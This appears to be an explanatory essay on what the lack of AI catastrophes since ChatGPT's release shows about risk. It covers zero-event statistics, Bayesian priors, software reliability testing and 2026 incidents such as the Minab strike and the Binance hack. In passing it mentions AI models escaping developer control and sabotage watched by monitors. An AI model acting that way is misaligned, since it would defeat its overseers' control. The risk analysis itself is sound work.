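# What the absence of AI catastrophes shows about the risk of one

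## The argument from an event-free record

An event-free record is a period, or a number of trials, in which nobody has observed the event of interest, for example thirty years of running a reactor without a meltdown or three hundred patients taking a new drug without a death. Engineers, regulators and insurers often have to judge a danger from such a record, because the accidents they care about most are rare. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence. AI systems have been in wide use since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and nobody has shown that one of them caused a disaster on the scale of a major industrial accident. Yet some of the people who build these systems believe that AI could kill everyone. The question is how much this record should lower estimates of the danger.

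The argument that they should lower it a great deal has four steps:

1. People have used AI widely for several years.
2. If the risk of a catastrophe were high, one would probably have happened by now.
3. None has happened.
4. So the risk is low.

The argument depends on the premise that if the risk were high, a catastrophe would have happened by now. This premise is the hardest to defend and the easiest to leave unstated.

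### Who argues this way

The argument is hard to find in print in so bare a form. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* comes nearest ("p(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI ends in ruin for humanity). It argues that there is "no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment" in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. Misalignment is a gap between what a model does and what its makers or users want. The article attributes the alarming episodes of 2026 to tests that pushed models to their limits, as test flights do with a prototype aircraft. But it does not call AI safe. It argues that people could do terrible damage with AI and that this danger deserves more attention.

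A more common argument draws on the record of earlier alarms. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, writes that "such extravagant concerns are hardly new" and recalls a British prime minister's warning, after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places fears about AI in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* notes that seventy years have passed since the mathematician John von Neumann worried in print about where technology was heading. Amar Bhidé, in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, cites the "gradual, diffused nature of technological development" from steam engines to antibiotics.

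All of these writers have picked a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate, and readers can dispute their choice. A list of failed alarms cannot yield a failure rate because it omits the warnings that came true, such as epidemiologists' warnings before 2020 about a pandemic. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which looks for a common pattern in predictions of technological doom, concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and that readers should judge it separately from the trend.

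Other sceptics hardly use the record at all. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, objects that every prediction of extinction by AI involves "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would unfold. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing".

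Equally few people say outright that the record shows nothing, though several talk as if they believed it. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, compares AI with the passenger airship, whose use ended after the Hindenburg fire in 1937. "A similar moment is a real risk for AI," he says in The News International's *Could global AI race end in ‘Hindenburg-style disaster’?*. Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, citing a report in The Economist, describes industry leaders who fear that such an event is still to come. In Reason's *AI is already killing people* (2026), an article on military targeting, Matthew Petti rejects the premise that nothing has happened.

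### What counts as a catastrophe, and whether one has happened

Petti's objection cannot be settled without a threshold, and California's Senate Bill 53 provides one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The bill, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) specifies that the damage must come from a single incident, so a catastrophe by this standard is a single incident that exceeds either limit. The figure of 50 has no special standing, since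 an earlier version of the bill set it at 100, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly.

An extinction-level event is a catastrophe that would leave nobody to record it. Other catastrophes can be enormous and still fall far short of extinction. Breakthrough Journal notes that a 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction through nuclear war only because the world has too few usable warheads, and that such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. Anyone alive to count extinction-level events will always find none, which is not true of ordinary catastrophes.

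Two events in 2026 pass the size threshold and involve AI. On 28 February, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths; a United Nations mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The American military was choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that incorporates Anthropic's AI model Claude. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site.

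The error predated the war. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the former military site was changing, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Officials who spoke about the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry also blamed staff who relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told reporters that humans were to blame, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* finds no proof in the available reporting that an AI system decided on the attack independently. The stale entry would have misled human planners too, and it is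 unclear whether slower planning would have given them time to catch it.

Then, on 29 October, thieves took more than $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day, analysts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign of AI in the theft. Four days later, Binance published an incident report saying that the attackers had infected an employee's computer through a fake job interview and then used an internal AI tool to take over the devices of two other engineers, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves the loss well above the line. But people ran this operation over several months, and the AI tool was one of several means they used. The FBI attributes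 the operation to a hacking unit of the North Korean state, as The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports.

The count therefore depends on whether "cause" includes "contribute to". No one has established that an AI system caused a catastrophe through its own action or error, so on the narrow reading the count is zero. If contribution is enough, the event-free record arguably ended at Minab. The bill's wording suggests the narrow reading, since it also names kinds of model conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human intervention, and escape from the control of a developer or user. On present evidence, neither event clearly fits that list. The narrow count is also the relevant one for most warnings about extinction,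 which concern AI systems that act outside human control.

Later news has not changed the count of zero. TechRadar's *Hackers are using AI to launch so many attacks* describes AI-assisted breaches of American intelligence agencies and a British ministry, apparently without the loss of the most sensitive data. It attributes a series of outages in banking and air traffic control to software updates that organisations rushed out for fear of such attacks. Many smaller harms have been recorded. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has numbered its incidents to at least 1,697. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported cyberattacks since 2023 with stated or suspected use of AI, and classes 25 of them as attacks that the AI ran on its own. It warns that it can count only what somebody noticed and wrote up. The count of zero catastrophes has the same limitation, though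 to a lesser degree. The loss of a school or of six billion dollars is hard to overlook, but AI's part in it may take months to emerge.

### When absence is evidence

The absence of an event is evidence for one hypothesis over a rival exactly when that absence is more probable under the first hypothesis than under the rival. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong as a general rule. Someone who searches a small drawer and finds no keys has good evidence that the keys aren't there, but a glance into a cluttered garage gives much weaker evidence because it could easily miss them.

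The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A person also starts with a prior, the probabilities that he or she gives to the competing hypotheses before taking the evidence into account. Bayes' rule combines the two, most simply in the form of odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is either 10% or 0.1%. The chance of three event-free years is 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the higher risk and 0.999³, or about 0.997, at the lower. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.73, so three event-free years cut the odds on the higher risk by about a quarter. A person who began at even odds would now give the higher risk a probability of 42%, and their average estimate of the yearly risk would fall from about 5% to 4.3%. A fourth event-free year would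 bring the ratio to 0.66. Cutting the odds tenfold would take about 22 event-free years in total.

The result depends heavily on which hypotheses are in play:

| Supposed yearly risk | Chance of three event-free years | Likelihood ratio against a yearly risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.729 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.970 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 0.997 | 1 |

Anyone who thought in 2023 that each year carried an even chance of catastrophe should have changed their mind by now. But few warnings imply a yearly risk that high. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is roughly 1% a year, and three years without a catastrophe would lower the odds that this rate is correct by less than 3%. Even that overstates the evidence against Hubinger's estimate,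 because his decade has barely begun.

The calculation also treats every year as equally dangerous. Exposure is how much opportunity the event has had to happen, and calendar years are only one way to count it. For an airline, flights are a better unit, and for AI, one might count messages or unsupervised tasks. The hazard rate is the chance of the event per unit of exposure, and it can change over time. A ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old have both survived every year so far, but the eighty-year-old has a much higher hazard rate.

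Some forecasters of AI risk expect the hazard to rise. Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* reports that Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the probability of a catastrophic loss of human control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called these figures subjective judgements. A steady 4% a year would give only 11.5% over three years, so the hazard would have to rise to almost 6% a year in the second and third years to reach 15%.

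The weak point of the argument from the record is that opposing views about future risk can predict the same quiet years. Suppose one person thinks AI will always be safe, and another thinks the systems of the past few years were nearly harmless but more capable ones will be very dangerous. Both expected the quiet years with near certainty, so the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1, and the record gives almost no reason to prefer either. If the pessimist always places the dangerous period in the future, no run of quiet years can count against the forecast, but none can count in its favour either, so support for it has to come from other evidence.

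Without such support, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior, and priors differ enormously. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two sets of forecasts. Nine forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, while a larger group of experts and practised forecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction through AI by the end of this century. The forecasts cover different outcomes and dates, so the comparison is rough, but a likelihood ratio of 0.73 does little to close a gap that large. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that "we are clueless" and that we learn little about the world from such numbers.

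That may be premature, because people do estimate the risk of events they have never seen. For years the American government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Daniel Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Statisticians can calculate how high a risk could plausibly be after a given number of trials without an event, and software engineers have asked how many hours a program must run without failure before anyone should trust it with lives. Such calculations require a defensible measure of exposure and some allowance for survivorship bias, the error of treating cases that survived a selection as typical of all cases. Accident investigators study near misses, events that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they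 split an accident into steps and component failures and combine the probabilities. Where they lack data, they ask experts, whose judgement can be checked against later events.

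## Upper bounds from zero events: the rule of three and Bayesian estimates

The obvious way to estimate an event's probability is to divide the number of times it has happened by the number of chances it had. If it has never happened, the estimate is always zero, so a surgeon with three operations and no failures gets the same estimate as one with three thousand. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reviews work by Quigley and Revie, who object that an estimate of zero is inadequate for anyone who needs to be cautious about risk. Statisticians instead calculate how high the probability could be before an event-free record would be surprising, or they start from a prior and update it on the record.

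### The rule of three

Suppose that an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it does not happen in one trial is 1 − p, so the chance that it does not happen in any of them is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the smaller this number becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and

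p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 300 patients take a new drug and none dies, the 95% upper bound on the risk of death is about 3/300, or 1%. The 3 comes from the choice of 95%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form as −ln(α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of error and n is the number of trials, so a 99% bound would be about 4.6/n.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule of three to doctors' attention in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12% per operation, depending on the series. Eypasch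 recommends the rule for more than 30 trials, but it is still close at 20, where it gives an upper bound of 15% and the exact bound is 14%.

Some dangers, such as earthquakes, can occur at any moment rather than in separate trials, so their risk is better expressed as a rate, λ, the average number of events per year. If events arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T, which is the rule of three with years in place of trials.

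### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method works. If analysts calculated such bounds for a great many dangers, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true probability. This does not mean that any particular bound has a 95% chance of being high enough. Classical statistics treats the true probability, p, as a fixed but unknown number, so the word "probably" cannot apply to it, as the mathematician John D. Cook explains in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. Saying that p is probably below 3/n requires a prior. Cook shows that a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, makes the statement true for large n.

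For a single record, the bound means that if the true probability were higher, a record with no events would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Every probability below the bound, including zero, remains compatible with the data, and the calculation does not show which is most likely. As Eypasch points out, a small series of operations has a higher bound than a large one simply because it is small, so a higher bound does not mean that an activity is more dangerous.

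The rule of three is easy to misuse as a forecast. After 300 patients without a death, it puts an upper limit of 3 on the average number of deaths to expect among the next 300, but the actual number can exceed the average by chance. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, find that a forecast of at most three deaths deserves between 87.5% and 93.75% confidence, and suggest a "Rule of Four" for the number of future events.

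### Four event-free years

If each of the roughly four years since ChatGPT's release counts as an event-free trial, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3/4, or 75%, on the annual probability of a catastrophe. The approximation is poor for only four trials, and the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. Taken alone, the record therefore counts at the 95% confidence level only against the view that a catastrophe is more likely than not in any given year.

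The 75% figure is correct if read as an average rate of 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, some years would have two or more and others none, so the chance of at least one in a given year would be 53%. Accepting less confidence lowers the bound only to 44% a year at 90% confidence and 16% at 50%.

The 95% upper bound would fall to 10% a year after 29 years without an event, and to 1% a year after 299. This test could not reject the yearly risk of about 1% implied by Evan Hubinger's forecast until about 2321.

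### Adding a prior

A Bayesian calculation produces an estimate as well as a bound, but it needs a prior over all the possible values of p. The usual choice is a beta distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. It has a convenient interpretation: a person with a Beta(a, b) prior reasons as if they had already seen a events in a + b trials. After n further trials without an event, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the probability of an event in the next trial is

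a / (a + b + n)

Statisticians have long used three priors to express ignorance. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives Beta(½, ½) here and is meant to keep answers consistent when p is converted to another scale, such as odds. J. B. S. Haldane's prior, Beta(0, 0), corresponds to having seen no trials. The table compares these with two invented priors that represent definite opinions about the yearly risk.

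| Prior | Chance of an event in the first year | After 4 event-free years | After 20 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1/6 (16.7%) | 4.5% | 0.33% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 1/10 (10%) | 2.4% | 0.17% |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm belief in about 10%, Beta(10, 90) | 10% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Firm belief in about 0.1%, Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.08% |

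Haldane's prior, Beta(0, 0), puts almost all its weight near 0 and near 1, and a single event-free year removes the weight near 1. The resulting distribution has infinite total weight, so it is not a true probability distribution, and the estimate of zero is only the limit that the formula approaches as a and b shrink to 0. Using zero as the estimate repeats the mistake of dividing no events by four years.

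The formula also shows why the result depends mainly on the prior when the record is short. Each quiet year adds one to the denominator. If a + b is 100 or 1,000, adding four hardly changes the estimate, as the last two rows show. If a + b is only 1 or 2, four years change it a great deal, but only because the starting point of 50% was never anyone's considered opinion. The numerator stays at a because no events have occurred, so Laplace's estimate remains close to twice Jeffreys's however many quiet years pass, although both shrink towards zero. *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) shows more generally that supposedly neutral priors influence the results most when few events have occurred, and that the effect persists at every sample size.

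Statisticians disagree about how to make estimates from zero events. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, finds no acceptable classical solution for detectors that register no counts and turns to Bayesian methods. Tuyl and colleagues support the uniform prior, partly because it is one of the few common choices that agree with the rule of three. By contrast, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that if the standard priors for expressing ignorance lead to very different results, none of them makes the analysis objective.

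Laplace's rule has a further problem over longer periods. After n event-free trials, it gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + z + 1) that the next z will also be event-free. Four years of AI without a catastrophe would thus imply a one-in-two chance of one within the next five years and a two-in-three chance within ten. These probabilities are high for a record with no catastrophes, and they come from the prior. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that the rule tends to overstate the chance of unprecedented events because it starts them at 50%, and recommends a lower starting value based on reference classes or common sense. Neither is easy to apply to AI. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed the problem in 1847. He calculated that after 100 instances with the same outcome, Laplace's rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all having that outcome too. He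 called this "at variance with all our notions" and explained that people rarely reason from the count alone.

Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932, in a rule distinct from the Beta(0, 0) prior. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau explain it in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023). Laplace's prior assigns zero probability to the event never happening, whereas Haldane assigns it one half and spreads the other half evenly over all values of p. After n event-free trials, the likelihood ratio in favour of "never" is n + 1. Four years without a catastrophe would therefore raise the probability that AI never causes one from 1/2 to 5/6, and cut the chance of one next year to 1/36, or about 3%.

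Four years without a catastrophe give this much reassurance because the rival hypothesis predicts catastrophes so often. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over all values of p expects one every other year. If the rival hypothesis is instead one catastrophe every hundred years, the same four years give a likelihood ratio of only 1.04, and the probability of "never" rises from 50% to 51%.

Even the choice of a year as the trial affects the estimate. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Epoch AI, 2022), Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists who have recorded no earthquakes in a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because treating every probability of an earthquake as equally likely is a different assumption for a decade than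 for a year. For AI, four yearly trials without a catastrophe give a 16.7% chance of one in the coming year, while 48 monthly trials give 19.7%. The exact classical bound is 53% a year either way.

Sevilla and Erdil looked for a prior on the rate λ that would give the same answer in any unit of time. The natural candidate, proportional to 1/λ, fails when there have been no events because, like Haldane's prior, it makes a future event impossible. They settled on a formula in which, after T years without an event, the chance of t more years without one is T/(T + t). For AI, this gives a 20% chance of a catastrophe in the next year. They warn that the formula does poorly when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait, so this 20% deserves little weight.

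### Informative priors and the cost of caution

Winkler and colleagues recommend an informative prior, one that includes what people already know. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's article, radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue show up on scans) that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients, and none has a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one, but hardly anyone would expect a replacement to be that much worse.

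Suppose instead that a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that it is no more than five times as risky. The beta prior that fits these judgements has a = 0.042 and b = 27.96, so it counts for as much as 28 earlier patients. After the 167 cases without an event, the estimated risk for the next patient is 0.022%, and the true risk has a 95% probability of being below 0.11%. When Winkler and colleagues varied the strength of the prior from 1 to 5,000 imaginary patients, that upper limit was never above 0.4%. The estimate for the next patient is more sensitive to the prior's strength. With the same prior average and the same data, it would be 0.145% at a strength of 5,000, almost seven times as high.

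Their second case shows how a deliberately cautious bound can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The screening programme was experimental, and the roughly 13,000 babies tested before her had all correctly tested negative. Her parents needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder, which depended on how often healthy babies test positive, and none had done so before.

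The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. At that rate, for every 250,000 babies, about 58 healthy ones would test positive along with the one who has the disorder, so Casey's chance of having it would be about 2%. Assuming a rate of zero would make it 100%. Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts, chose a Beta(1, 999) prior and estimated a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000. About 18 healthy babies in 250,000 would then test positive, and Casey's chance of having the disorder would be 5.3%. The supposedly cautious bound therefore makes her chance almost three times lower than their best estimate does. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) shows how sensitive the result is to this rate, since a single false positive in 13,000 would lower the probability from 100% to 4.9%.

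Overstating a danger is cautious only if it doesn't make another part of the decision less cautious. Suppose an AI company has a monitor that looks for sabotage by its models and has never raised a false alarm. If the company used an upper bound as its estimate of the false-alarm rate, it would take the monitor's first alarm too lightly. Upper bounds also distort comparisons between dangers, because they are highest where the records are shortest. A government that ranked technologies by their upper bounds would put the newest at the top, whatever their real risk. Winkler and colleagues advise analysts to report the whole distribution, and to use its average when a decision needs the probability of the next event.

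This advice is sound, but following it takes knowledge. The doctor had years of data on the old contrast agent, and Casey's parents had medical experts who understood the test, but an informative prior for AI catastrophe would have to come from forecasters who disagree widely. In a letter collected in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne observes that an investigator unwilling to consider a prior will still want the classical upper limit. The data support a limit of 53% for AI, but a limit that high is almost useless.

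### What the calculations assume

Both the classical bounds and the Bayesian estimates assume that the trials are independent, that each has the same probability of an event, that any event would have been detected, and that nobody chose where the record starts or stops based on its contents.

Independence fails when trials share a cause. One of Cook's readers pointed out that if typing errors cluster, 200 clean pages of a book are weaker evidence of a low error rate than 200 independent pages would be. Copies of the same AI model share the same weaknesses, so a million uneventful conversations with one model are far weaker evidence of safety than a million independent trials. The same reader noted that writers may edit their opening chapters more carefully than the rest, in which case the probability of an error is not constant and clean early pages are a poor guide to later ones. The probability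 of an AI catastrophe may also rise as systems become more capable.

Imperfect detection can remove the upper bound entirely. Suppose investigators recognise AI's part in only half of the catastrophes it causes. Even if AI caused one every year, there would be a 1 in 16 chance, just over 6%, of recognising none in four years. That is above the 5% threshold, so four years without a recognised catastrophe are compatible with any yearly risk up to 100%.

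The rule of three works fairly well even when the number of trials isn't fixed in advance. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* describes a simulation of a factory inspector who tests products until the first defect appears, then applies the rule to the clean run before it. Stopping there makes the clean run as long as it can be, yet the bound was at least as high as the true defect rate in about 95% of 10,000 repetitions. When the inspector stopped halfway through the run, it was high enough more than 99% of the time. The bound can be too low only if the clean run lasts more than 3/p trials, where p is the true defect rate, and the chance of that is about 5% regardless of when the inspector stops.

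The rule can mislead if the record starts just after a known event. Another of Cook's readers asked about a book with an error on the first page and none on the next 300, and whether the rule could be applied to those 300 pages alone. Doing so would ignore the only error found. The same problem would arise if someone counted the Minab school strike as an AI catastrophe and started the record the next day.

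The choice of which dangers to analyze can also introduce selection. If an analyst examines many kinds of catastrophe and calculates bounds only for those that have not happened, some will be on the list by luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds for the list as a whole. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* develops bounds for this situation, using the example of a New Zealand health report that distinguished 75 types of cancer among minority groups. *CITE* (2026), a paper on repeated sampling from language models, proves that a slightly higher bound can hold for every unseen outcome at once, whenever the trials stop, provided that each trial has a single outcome. With four trials, this bound is about 59% instead of 53%.

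No such correction is available for the choice of AI itself. Among twenty new technologies that each had a 53% yearly risk of catastrophe, one would on average get through its first four years without a catastrophe. People asking what that record showed could rely on the rule of three only if they also took the other nineteen into account.

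## Software that has not failed yet: operating hours and tests

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, sets a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour on the average probability of any system failure that would normally destroy an airliner. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, so they allowed Concorde one severe accident from system faults in ten million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

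Even this strict requirement leaves some risk. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single system, and each aircraft has many.

Many of the components that have to meet the requirement are now software. Engineers can measure how fast metal parts corrode and wear out by observing many copies. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when it receives an input that its designers handled wrongly, and nobody knows how many such mistakes remain or when the next one will cause a failure.

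### Testing for a billion hours

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A program that only just met the requirement would fail once in that time on average. By the rule of three, a program would have to run three times that long without failure to give 95% confidence that it met the requirement. Running many copies at once divides the time among them, but even 10,000 copies would need 34 years.

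*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) sets a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to failure is ten billion hours. If ten copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average. With a hundred copies, it would take 11,415 years. These systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

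Testers can also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, a method called reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. If that trend had continued, the program would have met their target after 23 repairs. But by then the bugs would have been so rare that finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

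Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 1/22 of the total testing time so far, and after 130 failures it was 1/70. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

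Testing can work if it runs much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to their target would take only 1.3 years if a program receives one input a day in service and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so tests of them can run little faster than real use.

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and lets manufacturers rely on disciplined development methods instead. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". The FAA defends its figures by arguing that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. That is a serious reply, but it relies on flying hours accumulated after the aircraft were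 approved. Those hours are also evidence for the whole approach, including the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and only weak evidence about any one program.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a failure-free test does show. Suppose that a program fails at random, at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour, and that it has just run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance of such a run is e^(−λt₀). To represent ignorance, they treat every value of λ as equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then weights each value by e^(−λt₀), and scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives the distribution

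t₀ × e^(−λt₀)

If λ were known, the chance of surviving another t hours would be e^(−λt). Averaging this over the distribution gives

∫ e^(−λt) × t₀ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where the integral runs over all values of λ from zero upwards. When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion. For an even chance of a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion. Sevilla and Erdil's formula for years without an event, reached by a different route, is the same.

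Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic. It gives as much weight to rates between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as to rates between 0 and 1, and no engineer would submit a program for approval with such expectations. So they asked how confident an engineer would have to be before a 1,000-hour test to conclude, if the program passes, that it has an even chance of surviving a million hours. One prior that leads to this result gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving that long before any testing. The test adds about four percentage points, and the other priors they consider start even closer to 50%.

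An engineer can draw only limited amounts of such confidence from the record of the development method. Even if the last ten programs written the same way all met the requirement, Laplace's rule gives a one in twelve chance that the next will not. Mathematical proof can also add confidence, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining several kinds of evidence helps but still falls short by several factors of ten.

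How strong a claim testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. A reactor protection system may need only a few lines of code, whereas air traffic control needs a vast network of programs. Many readers took the paper to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody could justify a claim about software. In their 2011 reply, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini deny saying this and call the idea of one limit for all systems absurd.

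The practical amount of testing had grown since the first paper, because faster computers could simulate very long tests. Other doubts then mattered more, such as whether engineers could trust the simulation and the procedure that marked each output right or wrong. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail at most once in ten million demands, while a later reactor design allowed only one failure in a billion.

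### Whether software has a failure rate

All these calculations assume that a program has a constant chance of failing. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject that assumption. They imagine a program that counts its runs and works perfectly until the count passes 65,535, when it fails. Another of their programs mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The rule of three would then put its failure rate below one in 11,680 hours, even though it would fail the next day.

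Defenders of the statistical approach reply that a program's faults may be constant, but its failures are effectively random because nobody knows when it will meet an input that exposes a fault. This is a good answer for faults that depend on chance events, such as an unusual combination of sensor readings. It fails for the leap day, because every copy of the program reaches that day at the same moment, so running more copies provides no more evidence about it.

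Daniels and Tudor conclude more broadly that running a million copies for an hour each is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Likewise, an AI developer who has checked a million ten-minute conversations has learned little about what the same model would do if it worked on one project for a month, keeping notes and acting on its earlier decisions. Some failures may take that long to develop.

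### Driverless cars

Testing takes a long time even for cars, which people drive a lot and crash often. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

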